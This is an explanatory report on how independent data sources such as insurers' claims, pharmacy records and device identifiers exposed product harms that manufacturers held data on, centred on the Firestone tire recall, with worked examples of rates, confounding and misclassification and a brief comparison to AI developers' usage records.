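# Independent Data Sources That Broke Manufacturers' Information Monopolies, and What Could Play That Role for AI

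## What is a manufacturer's information monopoly, and what breaks it?

A manufacturer has an information monopoly when it alone holds the data needed to tell whether its product causes harm. The term applies to drugs, medical devices, cars and tires, and also to general-purpose AI systems, whose developers keep most of the records of how people use them. Such monopolies are rarely complete. Insurers pay for crashes, hospitals treat patients, national registries log diagnoses, and some people who are harmed complain to a regulator or a reporter. Outsiders have used the resulting records to find or prove harms that a manufacturer had missed or kept quiet about. An independent source is data collected, or at least queried and published, by someone the manufacturer does not control.

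### Why the maker usually knows first

Customers with a faulty product have a reason to write to the company that made it, so reports of faults collect there. A car company receives warranty claims from its dealers, complaints from owners and, when somebody gets hurt, letters from lawyers. A drug company starts with more, since it ran the trials that won approval and holds the full results. Lawsuits add detail that may never become public. In September 2000 testimony published by the House Committee on Commerce (2001), Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a non-profit consumer group, said that Ford and the tire maker Firestone had been settling injury suits with gag orders. The committee's investigators found that Firestone had held claims for injury and damage from failing tires since 1992. It had shared none of this with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration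 (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, which had apparently never asked for it.

Many lawmakers concluded that a warning system based on cooperation between manufacturers and regulators was broken, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. An act that became law on 1 November 2000 requires manufacturers to regularly send NHTSA data on claims involving death or injury, counts of complaints and warranty claims, and field reports. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025), about 273 companies now do so each year, and the agency relies on these filings, along with its other data, when deciding whether to open a defect investigation.

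So the regulator sees more than it did in 2000, but mostly what manufacturers send it. According to the same notice, a member of the public, Eric Hein, checked the filings on truck trailers and found a manufacturer missing from the public search tool. NHTSA confirmed that the company had failed to file required reports for several quarters. Hein also thought manufacturers should have reported seven fatal crashes, but only one may have met the criteria for reporting. Four involved trailers well past the age at which the duty to report ends, and that age limit leaves a gap in what the regulator receives.

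Outsiders see even less. In instructions for the scheme's early filings, NHTSA promised makers that it would keep their data on warranty claims, field reports and consumer complaints confidential. Ditlow told the House Committee on Commerce that even the complaints drivers sent straight to the agency had become harder to use. His group used to call the drivers to ask for the tire's identification number, which most complaints left out. By 2000 the agency withheld drivers' names from outsiders and passed them only to the manufacturer, through a box on the complaint form.

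In medicine, too, some evidence of harm reaches regulators through the manufacturer. Doctors and patients in the United States voluntarily report suspected harms either to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the company, which must pass on what it hears. Regulators call these spontaneous reports. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*, examined 17,897 reports on three classes of diabetes drug and found that companies had submitted 55% of the Canadian reports and 24% of the UK reports. They also measured how complete each report was, checking for basic facts such as age, sex and route of administration. In Canada, company reports were 57% complete on average, against 82% for those that patients and clinicians sent directly. In the UK, company reports were 69% complete, against 80% or more for direct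 reports. The companies may not have omitted anything, since the person who first reported may have told them less, but the regulator still receives less information.

Nearly all the reports about a medical device can come from its manufacturer. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* found 1,016 usable reports on a magnetically expanding spinal rod, and the manufacturer had sent 1,006 of them. Manufacturers can also report late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, studied more than 4.4 million device reports filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 13.6% of them after the 30-day deadline, and more than two-thirds of the late ones arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in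 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Many other reports had missing or invalid dates, so it is unclear whether they were on time.

### Counts, rates and confounding

Reports of harm supply a numerator, the number of harms. Judging risk also requires a denominator, the amount of use, measured in people, doses or miles. Suppose a regulator has 40 reports of liver injury for drug A and 10 for drug B. If 2 million people take A and 100,000 take B, the rates are 2 per 100,000 for A and 10 per 100,000 for B, so B's rate is five times A's even though A has four times as many reports. Epidemiologists express such comparisons as a relative risk, which is the risk among the exposed (people who used the product) divided by the risk among the unexposed. Here A's users stand in for the unexposed, so B's relative risk is 5.

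The FDA's database of adverse event reports does not record how many people take each drug. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million reports in it on 11 March 2026. The arthritis drug Humira had the most, with 662,612, and aspirin had 492,061. Lakhan warns against using these counts to measure risk, because they depend on how many people take a drug, how long it has been on sale and how readily people report problems.

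The number of reports can itself be misleading. From 2004 to 2007, Eli Lilly's Prozac made up 4.5% of US prescriptions for the antidepressant fluoxetine, yet Lilly submitted almost 50% of the fluoxetine reports. Taken at face value, those shares would make Prozac about twenty times as dangerous per prescription as generic fluoxetine. U.S. Pharmacist, citing Lilly's figures, explains that brand-name companies also receive reports about pills made by generic competitors. Under-reporting distorts counts in the other direction. When Ditlow's group began work on an earlier Firestone tire in the 1970s, it was getting at most 100 tire complaints a year, compared with 15,000 about vehicles, because a driver with one failed tire usually just replaces it.

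If the toy figures are right and every injury reached the regulator, chance is a poor explanation of the gap. With 10 observed cases, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18, and even 5 would leave B's rate well above A's. Confounding, a misleading association that arises because users and non-users differ in other ways, is a more serious possibility. For example, liver injury might strike 11 in every 100,000 people over 70 and 1 in every 100,000 younger people, whichever drug they take, while doctors give B mostly to the older group.

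| | Users over 70 | Expected cases | Users 70 or under | Expected cases | All cases | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 200,000 | 22 | 1,800,000 | 18 | 40 | 2 |
| Drug B | 90,000 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

The last column still shows a fivefold difference, although neither drug has hurt anyone and the relative risk within each age group is exactly 1. To discover this, an outsider needs to know the users' ages as well as their number. In real life, the outsider would also need to know their illnesses, their other medicines and perhaps whether they smoke.

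Regulators separate a signal from a finding. A signal is information suggesting a possible new harm that nobody has yet tested. The European Medicines Agency's guidance page *Signal management* adds that a signal does not directly mean the medicine caused the event. Dal Pan, an FDA drug-safety official, similarly defines an adverse event as any unexpected medical occurrence in a patient on a drug, and an adverse drug reaction as one that the drug caused. The usual other explanations are the disease being treated, another drug, or coincidence, according to the FDA's notes to its data, in a copy kept by the NBER, an American economics research body.

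Reports without a denominator are still useful when the harm is rare. If almost nobody suffers a certain kind of injury, a handful of cases among the users of one product stands out. Reports of heart attacks are harder to interpret, because thousands of users would have had one anyway. The FDA describes its database as especially good for events with a rare background rate and less useful for common ones.

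### Three jobs for an outsider

Ditlow told the committee that in 30 years of looking his group had "never seen or found an automobile defect" before the manufacturer had. He was campaigning for more disclosure, and his remark probably conflates having complaints that show a defect with recognizing the defect. But the admission didn't flatter his own group, and it fits the way complaints travel. If he was right, outsiders are seldom the first to find a car defect. Ditlow did claim to have been ahead of the regulator. In March 2000 he warned a tire-industry conference about Firestone tires on Ford Explorers, two months before NHTSA opened its investigation.

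Outsiders can notice a harm before the manufacturer does, prove a harm that the manufacturer knows of but plays down, and force somebody to act. Success at one does not guarantee the others.

Outsiders can notice a harm before the manufacturer does when the manufacturer's files are incomplete. A complaint exists only if someone connects the injury with the product, and people often do not. Dedefo and colleagues cite a review of studies in which between 6% and 66% of the reactions that patients described were missing from their medical records. A doctor who sees several patients with the same unusual condition, and asks each of them what they take, may therefore notice the harm before the company does. This requires detailed information on a few cases and hardly any statistics.

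Proving harm is harder, because the manufacturer will blame age, illness or chance, and will sometimes be right. It requires knowing how many people used the product and comparing them with a fair control group, as in the dispute over whether the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks.

Regulators sometimes act on very little evidence and sometimes fail to act on a good deal of it. Ditlow reminded the committee that NHTSA had opened one of its landmark cases, over Kelsey-Hayes wheels, on a single complaint. The wheels' failure rate was 0.2%, and the court's test weighed the frequency of failures against their severity. Yet an insurer's warning about the Firestone tires went unanswered from July 1998 until a Houston television station covered the story in 2000.

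### Five tests of a source

The same questions can be put to any body of data, whether an insurer's claims files or a newspaper's collection of court papers.

- Does it record exposure? The source should show who used the product, when and how much, including the users who came to no harm. Databases of reports fail here, since they hold only the people something happened to.
- Does it record the outcome? A sales ledger is an excellent record of exposure and contains no injuries. Outcomes can also be patchy. In the Canadian data, reports that came through companies stated how the patient fared in 47% of cases, against about 75% of those sent directly.
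- Does it offer a comparison group? This means people who did not use the product, or who used a rival one, with enough information about them to deal with confounding.
- Can the maker block its use or publication? Gag orders and confidentiality rules are the obvious means. Control of the denominator is a quieter one. The researchers behind *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, on a device that fixes grafts inside arteries, found no public count of implants and had to accept the manufacturer's estimate of around 7,000 systems. Those who wrote *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* likewise got their sales figures from the company. Both makers cooperated, but a maker that refuses can leave a study with no rate to report.
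- Does anyone act on it? A source may do well on the other four and change nothing. Spontaneous reports do badly on exposure and comparison, and yet the FDA describes individual patient reports as the most common source that companies use to update the safety information on a drug's label.

It also matters who pays for the data. State Farm, then the largest American car insurer, told the House Committee on Commerce that it collects claims data for business purposes, including recovering money from the makers of faulty products. Such an insurer has reason to look for defects and none to protect the manufacturer, though it might be too quick to blame the product. The business purpose also limits the data. State Farm's head office saw only the cases that local claims handlers chose to phone in, so its numbers were never a full count. A manufacturer that funds a registry or a study has the opposite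 incentive, and the greater danger is that some questions are never asked, rather than that the figures are false.

A publicly funded data source is independent of the manufacturer but vulnerable to budget cuts. In the 1970s NHTSA surveyed 100,000 vehicles to learn how often different tires failed. By 2000, Ditlow said, it could no longer afford to, and one member of the committee said its funding had fallen by a third since 1980. Existing records may be a cheaper source of data. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial on the device study in which researchers called for "active surveillance", which means searching the records of routine care for harms instead of waiting for reports. Hospitals and insurers already keep those records for treatment and billing, so much of the cost is already covered.

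## How can outsiders tell who used a product?

A researcher could use hospital and insurance records to count every heart attack in a region, but could not tell whether a painkiller raised the risk without knowing who was taking it. Epidemiologists use the term exposure ascertainment for establishing who used which product, when and how much.

Outsiders can tell who used a product only if it has an identifier, a code specific enough to single it out, and someone records that code with the user's name. Most products already carry a code. The usual problem is that nobody records it, or that only the manufacturer does.

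### Why pharmacy claims work so well

When an American pharmacist fills a prescription for an insured patient, the pharmacy sends the insurer a claim with the patient's membership number, the date, the quantity and a National Drug Code. The code identifies the company, product and package, so it distinguishes Prozac from generic fluoxetine. People who report side effects often confuse the two.

The pharmacy has to enter the right code to get paid, and the insurer has a reason to check it. Neither gains anything by hiding a drug's side effects. The pharmacist also creates the record on the day the patient collects the drug, before anyone knows whether it will do harm, so a later illness cannot influence what the record shows.

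Desai, Matheny and colleagues (2021), in *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system*, explain why the FDA built Sentinel, its system for monitoring drug safety, mainly on insurance claims. While a person belongs to a health plan, the claims capture all outpatient dispensing as well as medical visits and hospital stays. Membership dates are just as useful, because a researcher can reasonably count someone as a non-user if that person belonged to the plan all year and has no claim for the drug.

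Electronic health records contain more clinical detail than insurance claims, but most American ones omit the care that patients receive from other hospitals and clinics. They also show what a doctor ordered, which the patient may never have collected. A claim is better evidence of use because it shows that a pharmacy filled the prescription, though it cannot show that the patient took the pills.

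### What the claims miss

Insurance claims record a drug only when someone asks an insurer to pay for it, so a person who buys ibuprofen at a supermarket looks the same in the data as one who never takes it. This rules out most studies of over-the-counter drugs that rely on claims alone, and it also weakens studies of prescription drugs. For example, aspirin affects the risk of both heart attacks and bleeding, but a researcher using claims to compare two prescription painkillers usually can't tell which patients also take it.

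Free samples cause a less obvious error. If a doctor hands over four weeks' supply, the patient's first claim for the drug appears a month after the first dose. The researcher will wrongly count a bad reaction in the second week among the non-users, and if the patient stops because of it, no claim will ever appear. The users who appear in the data are those who tolerated the drug, so it looks safer than it is.

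Patients also pay cash, perhaps because a generic costs less than their share of the insured price or because their plan doesn't cover the drug. If they buy directly from the manufacturer, the company may hold the only record of who used its product, much as AI developers hold most records of how people use their systems.

Dietary supplement use is even harder to trace. People buy supplements without a prescription, insurers seldom pay for them, and two bottles with the same herb on the label may differ in what they contain. A doctor who suspects a supplement generally has to ask the patient to bring in the bottle. Drugs given during a hospital stay are also hard to trace, since hospitals often bill for the stay as a whole.

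### What bad records do to a relative risk

Suppose that 20,000 people in a population of 100,000 take a drug. Over a year, 1% of users develop a certain disease, compared with 0.5% of non-users. That makes 200 cases among users and 400 among non-users, a relative risk of 2.

Now suppose the records list only half of the users, and also list 10% of the non-users as users, perhaps because those people collected the drug but never took it. Epidemiologists call such errors misclassification. The researcher sees only the two total rows in the table below.

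| Group | People | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as users, and were | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Recorded as users, but were not | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| **All recorded users** | **18,000** | **140** | **0.78%** |
| Recorded as non-users, but were users | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Recorded as non-users, and were | 72,000 | 360 | 0.5% |
| **All recorded non-users** | **82,000** | **460** | **0.56%** |

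The measured relative risk is 0.78 divided by 0.56, or about 1.39. The drug doubles the risk, but a researcher would report an increase of only 39%, which the manufacturer could more plausibly blame on age or illness. The measured increase is too small because only 56% of the recorded users took the drug and 12% of the recorded non-users also took it, so the two groups are more alike than they should be.

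When few people use a product, false entries do far more to hide a harm than missing ones. Suppose the drug has only 1,000 users in the same population, with the same risks and error rates. The records now list 500 real users and 9,900 false ones, and the measured relative risk drops to 1.04. If the records missed half the users but listed no false ones, the measured relative risk would be 1.99, almost exactly right, although it would be based on five cases among the users instead of ten. This is another reason to favor pharmacy claims, because their errors are mostly omissions.

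All this assumes that the errors fall equally on the sick and the healthy. When they don't, bad records can make a harmless product look dangerous. If the drug taken by the original 20,000 users does nothing, and 0.5% of everybody falls ill, there will be 100 cases among users and 400 among non-users. This time the researcher asks people whether they took the drug. People who have fallen ill tend to go back over everything they took, so 90% of the sick users might remember the drug, against 50% of the healthy ones. If nobody reports taking it by mistake, the survey will show 10,040 apparent users with 90 cases, and 89,960 apparent non-users with 410. The relative risk will be 1.97 for a drug with no effect.

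The opposite can happen too, as with the free samples, where patients who reacted badly dropped out of the records. Even errors that are equally common among the sick and the well pull the result towards 1 only on average, and chance can push a single small study the other way. A researcher therefore can't assume a result from poor records understates the harm, unless there is reason to think the errors were unrelated to who fell ill.

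### Cars, and the tires on them

Cars are nearly as easy to trace as prescription drugs. Each modern car has a 17-character vehicle identification number that identifies the manufacturer, model year, assembly plant and individual vehicle. Registration offices and insurers routinely record this number, so outsiders can find out how many cars of a given model are on the road and which of them had crashes.

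But the number describes the car as it left the factory, and owners replace tires. Each tire has its own identification number on the sidewall, which gives the plant and week of manufacture, but registration offices don't need it, and an insurer settling a claim may not either. An outsider usually learns it only if the driver supplies it. In his written statement to the House Committee on Commerce, Ditlow noted that the number was on the side of the tire facing the underside of the car, and that few complainants gave it or even the tire's size and model. Since NHTSA now withheld the drivers' names, his group could no longer ask them.

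The missing tire number mattered because the failures were concentrated in tires from one plant, and complaints without the number couldn't show that. According to the committee's investigators, Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, made 17 to 18% of the tires in question but accounted for 57% of the tread separations (in which the tread peels off the tire) in 1999. If the plant's share of the tires in use matched its share of production, its tires failed at about six times the rate of the others.

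Ford claimed it couldn't see it either. Jacques Nasser, its chief executive, testified that the lawsuits and complaints that had reached Ford showed no trend. The company "cracked the code" only after it obtained Firestone's claims data, which it had to request four times, and sorted the claims by month, plant, tire type and vehicle type. Nasser had an obvious interest in presenting Ford as uninformed, and Ditlow recalled that Ford's own files held about 1,100 owner reports of blowouts, tread separations and other tire failures. Both accounts fit the point about identifiers, since a company may have many complaints without being able to tell which tires are bad.

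Ditlow did not accept that the Decatur plant was the whole problem. He asked why, if the plant was to blame, Firestone was not recalling the other tires it made there, and why Ford had recalled 16-inch tires abroad when the American recall covered 15-inch ones. He could not test the explanation because NHTSA had not published its list of 88 deaths, which would have shown the plant, size and model of each tire. His group had sued Ford and Firestone in August 2000, asking a court to order the replacement of every tire in the three product lines, whatever its size or plant. That demand was reasonable on the evidence he had, but better data might have justified a narrower one or shown that the broad one was right.

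NHTSA could have kept its defensible policy of protecting drivers' names and still pressed every complainant for the tire number, though some would have thrown the tire away by then. To turn those numbers into failure rates, Ditlow would also have needed to know how many tires each plant had made, and Firestone held that information.

### Implants that nobody can name

Medical implants have a good identifier, the unique device identifier (UDI). The FDA requires manufacturers to use UDIs and keeps a central database of them. One part of a UDI, called the device identifier, identifies the manufacturer and product, and another part gives production details such as the lot number or expiration date. Researchers can use the device identifier to compare a model with its rivals, and the production details to compare a bad batch with a good one. FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System* describes the system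 as fully implemented.

According to *Optimizing Use of Real‐World Data in Regulatory Decision Making for Medical Devices*, identifying the device is the most crucial element in any source of routine data, yet such data often don't identify it. Device registries, such as the national ones that log each hip implant, are the exception. The problem extends beyond the United States. Korea requires documentation of unique device identifiers (UDIs) for implants, but *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* found only broad terms such as "PD catheter" in its billing-based data, which did not show which product a patient had, let alone which lot.

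Grouping products this way hides a bad one. If ten companies sell equal numbers of a catheter under one billing code, and one company's version doubles the rate of infection, the rate for the whole code rises by only a tenth. Vague descriptions can also make a safe product look unsafe. *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, a study of randomly chosen hip and knee implants, cautions that some sources described implants ambiguously, which may have inflated the share that appeared to have a safety signal.

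In the United States, the obvious remedy is to put device identifiers on insurance claims, which already include drug identifiers. Efforts to do this have lasted more than a decade. MedTech Dive reported that the inspector general of the federal health department recommended the change for implants in 2016, after finding that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, could not properly track what it spent on replacing recalled or defective devices. A year later, Senator Elizabeth Warren was still calling the change a "no-brainer" (Brennan 2017, *Sen. Warren*).

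Hospitals and doctors objected to the cost and the extra work, and some argued that recording the number in health records was good enough. Under a compromise reached within the standards body X12, a new version of the electronic claim would have room for the device identifier but not the lot number (FDA, 2023). The field would be only for high-risk implants, and only if both the hospital and the insurer agreed to exchange the identifier. This could leave many users out of the data, and if the hospitals that opted in differed from the others, the omissions would not be random.

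Even this has not taken effect. In June 2023 a federal advisory committee recommended against adopting the new version. Tennant (2026), in *CMS Listening Session*, lists the committee's reasons: doubts about upgrading only some types of transaction, too little evidence on costs and benefits, and no provision for coming changes to diagnosis and drug codes. None of these concerned the device field, although the committee also urged the FDA to look at the objections to that field. Claims therefore still use a format that the health department adopted in 2009.

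In December 2025, X12 recommended moving to a later version, 8060 (X12, 2025). It describes each version as building on the last, so the device field has presumably survived. In July 2026, the agency that runs Medicare was still gathering opinions and asked whether the industry's software suppliers would be ready in about three years. WEDI's *Federal Policy Consultation Report* (2026), which the agency requested from an industry advisory group, records support for the change but also complaints about its cost and competing federal deadlines. Many respondents wanted around two years to prepare after a final rule, and as of July the agency had not yet proposed a rule. American claims therefore seem unlikely to provide a useful supply of device identifiers before 2029.

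Hospital records are changing sooner. WEDI (2026) reports that from 2027, hospitals in a Medicare program must attest that they used certified health-record software to capture and store the complete UDI of each implant. The attestation is a yes-or-no answer and does not itself send any identifiers to researchers. The larger difficulty, according to the FDA's 2023 letter, is that patients often seek follow-up care somewhere other than the hospital that put the implant in, and each hospital's separate records do not follow them. To find out how often a particular model fails, a researcher will have to join each patient's operation record to the insurer's claims for whatever happened afterwards.

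## How did an insurer spot the Firestone tire failures?

Car crash records rarely identify the part that failed. State Farm's claims staff sometimes recorded the tire, because the company could recover what it had paid if a tire had caused the crash. Those records led one employee, Samuel Boyden, to warn NHTSA about Firestone's tires two years before the recall. He told the House Committee on Commerce about this in September 2000.

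### Why an insurer looks for causes

When a tire loses its tread and a customer's car rolls over, State Farm pays for the car, minus the customer's deductible. If the tire was at fault, the insurer can then seek both its payment and the deductible from the tire's manufacturer, a process called subrogation. This gives insurers a reason to find out what caused a crash even when the cause doesn't affect what they owe the customer.

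A recall or an open investigation helps an insurer win such a claim. State Farm trained its claims handlers to notice anything unusual, and they could phone head office in Bloomington, Illinois, to ask whether anyone already knew of the problem. Boyden's unit answered and logged these calls. State Farm had 37 million policies and insured about one in five American cars, so it was likely to see even a rare fault more than once.

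Boyden's log could not show the rate of failure because handlers chose which cases to phone in. An insurer can calculate failure rates by dividing its claims for each model by the number of those cars it covers, as the industry's pooled loss statistics do, but the log had a different purpose.

### Four phone calls and an e-mail

In June 1998 a claims handler phoned Boyden about a Firestone ATX tire that had lost its tread. Three more calls came in July. Boyden searched his older records and found 17 similar cases, bringing the total to 21, including two deaths. Fourteen involved Ford Explorers from the 1991 to 1995 model years. He had seen no such pattern with any other tire. On 22 July he told NHTSA by phone and followed up with an e-mail.

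Nobody at NHTSA replied about the tires, though Boyden was in regular contact with the agency. The two organizations shared information on about 150 investigations a year, but usually because NHTSA had asked, and unprompted warnings were rare.

Boyden told the committee that he had reported a trend in claims and couldn't say whether there was a defect. His caution was justified, because many of the reports would have involved Explorers even if the tires failed equally often on every vehicle. The Explorer was the country's most popular sport utility vehicle, and most Explorers came with these Firestone tires. The stronger evidence was that all the files described the same kind of failure.

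By the end of 1998, claims handlers had phoned in ten more cases. Boyden reported these to NHTSA by phone in mid-1999, but he did not log the call and NHTSA has no record of it. When someone from NHTSA called him about other matters on 2 December 1999, he mentioned the tires again and about 35 further reports. NHTSA first asked him about the tires in April 2000, and on 25 April he sent a breakdown of 70 reports since 1996 by year and tire type.

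The table compares the running totals that State Farm, NHTSA and Firestone each had. The Firestone figures are approximate and come from subtracting later claims from the 1,800 total that the committee's investigators found.

| | Reports in State Farm's log | Complaints to NHTSA | Claims against Firestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1998 | 31 | 32 | about 850 |
| End of 1999 | 66 | 46 | about 1,600 |

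The complaints column overstates what the agency could easily have found at the time. An investigator found the 32 complaints in 2000 by searching broadly and reading each summary. An ordinary search at the end of 1998 would have found 14 complaints about these tires, only one of which mentioned tread separation. Boyden already had 21 cases in July of that year.

### Why NHTSA did nothing

Sue Bailey, who had run NHTSA for three weeks when she testified, defended the decision not to investigate. Firestone had made about 47 million of the tires by the end of 1999, and the agency had received 46 complaints in nine years, roughly one per million tires. All tires fail sometimes, and the agency had received hundreds of complaints about other companies' tires. Even with State Farm's 21 cases added, she said, the total would not have triggered an investigation.

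However, the denominator was too large. Firestone recalled 14.4 million of the 47 million tires in August 2000 and more in 2001, but the agency's count also included many tires that nobody has shown to be defective, which lowered the rate. It also included newer tires that had not had time to fail. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001), from its later investigation, concluded that the treads generally separated only after several years of use. The numerator was too small, since the table shows dozens of claims against Firestone for every complaint to NHTSA. The complaints about other tires prove little without the number of those tires in use.

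Probably no one at NHTSA reasoned this way in 1998, either. Bailey first testified that an analyst had reviewed the e-mail and left a written report. Later in the same session, she corrected herself and said staff had written that document in August 2000 to reconstruct events. The analyst had told the committee's investigators that he did not remember receiving the e-mail. The agency had no fixed threshold for opening an investigation, and in 1994 it had opened one into a Michelin tire after five complaints and no injuries.

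Boyden's partial explanation was that NHTSA might have left State Farm's reports out of its public database because the company had removed names and vehicle identification numbers to protect customers' privacy. If the agency's engineers wanted more information, they could ask him, and claims handlers would contact the customers. Bailey said agency staff should have entered the reports anyway.

Committee members also asked why NHTSA had overlooked its own database of fatal crashes, which by their count included 29 deaths in Explorers with these tires by the end of 1998. The agency replied in writing that nobody could have searched the database for Firestone because it did not record the make of tire.

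The agency's mistake was to judge the 21 reports only as grounds for a recall. They didn't justify one, but they were reason enough to ask Firestone what it knew. Bailey agreed under questioning that a manufacturer had to hand over its claims if NHTSA requested them. A request at the end of 1998 would have produced about 850 claims, and she conceded that having them would have changed the course of events.

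### Lawyers, consultants and a Houston station

People suing Firestone had some of the evidence well before NHTSA did. At least 15 lawsuits were under way by the end of 1996, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. That year several state agencies in Arizona demanded new tires after treads separated on their Explorers. Firestone sent six engineers, who blamed abuse and under-inflation.

Lawsuits can force a company to produce documents. After Jessica Taylor, a 14-year-old from Texas, died in an Explorer in October 1998, a state judge ordered Firestone to give complaints and employees' testimony from earlier cases to her family's lawyer, according to Time's *When Tires Kill* (2001). But gag orders in settlements kept much of this evidence from spreading, and Bailey said plaintiffs' lawyers had told the agency nothing about their cases before it noticed a trend. A lawyer's duty is to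 the client, who may get a larger settlement by agreeing to secrecy.

In late 1999 Strategic Safety, a consulting firm, told Ditlow's Center for Auto Safety about the settlements. Ditlow gave the firm the leading role in uncovering the problem. By then there were enough lawsuits and rollovers to interest local reporters in Texas, California and Florida.

On 7 February 2000 the Houston station KHOU broadcast a report on the tires that featured two deaths and alluded to others. NHTSA asked the station for details and never got them, but the publicity led drivers, other news outlets and lawyers to send in reports. The agency opened its investigation on 2 May with 90 reports, including 33 crashes and four deaths. On 4 August it suggested a recall to Firestone, which announced one on 9 August. The recall covered 14.4 million tires, of which about 6.5 million were still on the road. The industry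 later reported replacing more than 92% of those, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firestone Tire Recall*.

Complaints rose from just over 300 on the day of the recall to 1,400 by the end of the month. Tires can't have started failing several times as often in three weeks, so most of the increase must have come from people reporting older failures. The earlier rise after the broadcast probably had the same cause. NHTSA had taken the small number of complaints in the 1990s as a sign that few tires were failing, but the number was low partly because few drivers thought of writing to a regulator.

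Billy Tauzin, the congressman who presided at the hearing, called the station and Boyden the heroes of the affair. Another member, Bart Stupak, pointed out that Ford, Firestone and NHTSA had all known far more in 1998 and 1999 than the station did.

### What Ford and Firestone already had

Injury and damage claims against Firestone rose from 16 in 1992 to 772 in 1999. The company told the committee's staff that tire makers did not analyze such claims for defects because there were too few. John Dingell, the committee's senior Democrat, found it curious that 1,600 claims were too few for Firestone when 21 had been enough for State Farm. Goodyear said it routinely checked its own claims for trends. The committee also had records suggesting that some people at Firestone had analyzed the 1998 claims and seen that the ATX tire and the Decatur plant stood out.

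Firestone officials told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that the evidence was in financial reports on lawsuits and claims, which the company's engineers did not routinely read. State Farm also collected its data for financial reasons, but Boyden's job included looking through it.

Ford had its own warnings, mostly from abroad. In 1998 a Ford dealer in Saudi Arabia, who had been complaining about the tires since 1997, wrote, "Do we have to have a fatality before any action is taken". According to a March 1999 memo, Firestone's lawyers had major reservations about notifying owners there, partly because they thought the companies would have to tell the US Department of Transportation. Ford began replacing the tires in the Gulf states that September without telling NHTSA, which had no rule requiring it to. Jacques Nasser, Ford's chief executive, said the company's best data at the time had shown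 no problem in the United States. Bailey said she would have opened an investigation if the agency had known about the replacements.

Within days of finally obtaining Firestone's claims in late July 2000, Ford linked 46 deaths to three 15-inch tire models. Ford also had a comparison that it made public only after the recall. It had fitted Goodyear tires of similar size and construction to about 500,000 Explorers from 1995 to 1997, and its executives said those tires had suffered virtually no tread separations. Ford had an interest in blaming the tire rather than the vehicle, but NHTSA also found that the Goodyear tires had performed far better.

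The same claims helped to settle whether the problem was confined to the Decatur plant, as the limits of the first recall implied and Ditlow doubted. A simple count of failures would have misled investigators because the tires differed in age. For example, two plants might each make a million equally bad tires, of which one in 10,000 loses its tread in the fourth year of use and none does so earlier. If plant A made its tires in 1994 and plant B in 1997, then by the start of 2000 plant A's tires would have had 100 failures and plant B's none.

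NHTSA therefore compared tires after similar periods of service. Tires that Firestone had not recalled, from plants in North Carolina and Quebec, were failing in much the same pattern as the recalled ATX. In October 2001 the agency made an initial finding of a defect in the versions for sport utility vehicles made before May 1998, when Firestone improved a strip of rubber between the steel belts. Firestone recalled more tires in the same month as the finding. Ditlow was right that the defect extended beyond Decatur, but the evidence did not support his demand to recall every tire in the three product lines.

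### Did State Farm warn Firestone in 1997?

A week after the recall, State Farm's spokesmen gave conflicting accounts. Bill Sirola said that the insurer had noticed an unusually high number of accidents as early as 1997 and had begun complaining to Firestone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Farm Says It Alerted Firestone to Problem in ’97* (2000). Another spokesman, Steve Vogel, denied this to Reuters the day the article appeared, saying that State Farm had only asked for reimbursement in cases where the tires were at fault. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that Firestone denied receiving a formal report.

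Both men may have been describing the same letters, since a demand for reimbursement is a kind of complaint. State Farm's head office knew of at least six such claims against Firestone. But Boyden's testimony supports Vogel, because Boyden noticed the pattern only in mid-1998 and had no contact at Firestone. Sirola also placed the warning to NHTSA in 1999, a year after the e-mail. Most likely, Firestone received separate bills, each for damage attributed to a tire, and nobody at State Farm told the company that they formed a trend.

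Firestone settled some of these claims, usually without accepting blame. The settlements State Farm checked had no confidentiality terms, so the insurer, unlike families who had accepted gag orders, could tell the regulator what it had seen.

### What the TREAD Act changed

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act became law eight weeks after the hearing. NHTSA had always been able to request a manufacturer's claims, but it had to suspect a problem before it knew what to request. Under the act's early warning reporting, manufacturers must regularly send in claims and other data without being asked. They must also report their recalls abroad. If these rules had applied in the 1990s, NHTSA would have received Firestone's rising claims and reports of the tire replacements in the Gulf.

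Outsiders gained less, because the act sent the data to NHTSA, which keeps much of it confidential. Ditlow had told the committee that the data should go either to an independent body or to NHTSA on condition that groups like his could see it. The public can search the claims involving death or injury. If that search had existed in 1999, an outsider could have seen injury claims against Firestone rising, which is more than Ditlow could see when he sued. But the outsider would have missed the many treads that came off without hurting anyone, and would still have needed Firestone's production figures to work out a rate.

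The reporting duty also falls on manufacturers, not insurers. Bailey had wanted to formalize the arrangement with State Farm and include other companies. Without a formal arrangement, an insurer's warning depends on an employee noticing a pattern and deciding to write to the agency, and on someone there reading the message.

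## What do insurance losses reveal about vehicles?

State Farm's log could not provide a failure rate, but insurers' pooled records show how often each car model leads to a claim. Two US non-profits use such records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tests cars and studies crashes, and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), analyzes claims.

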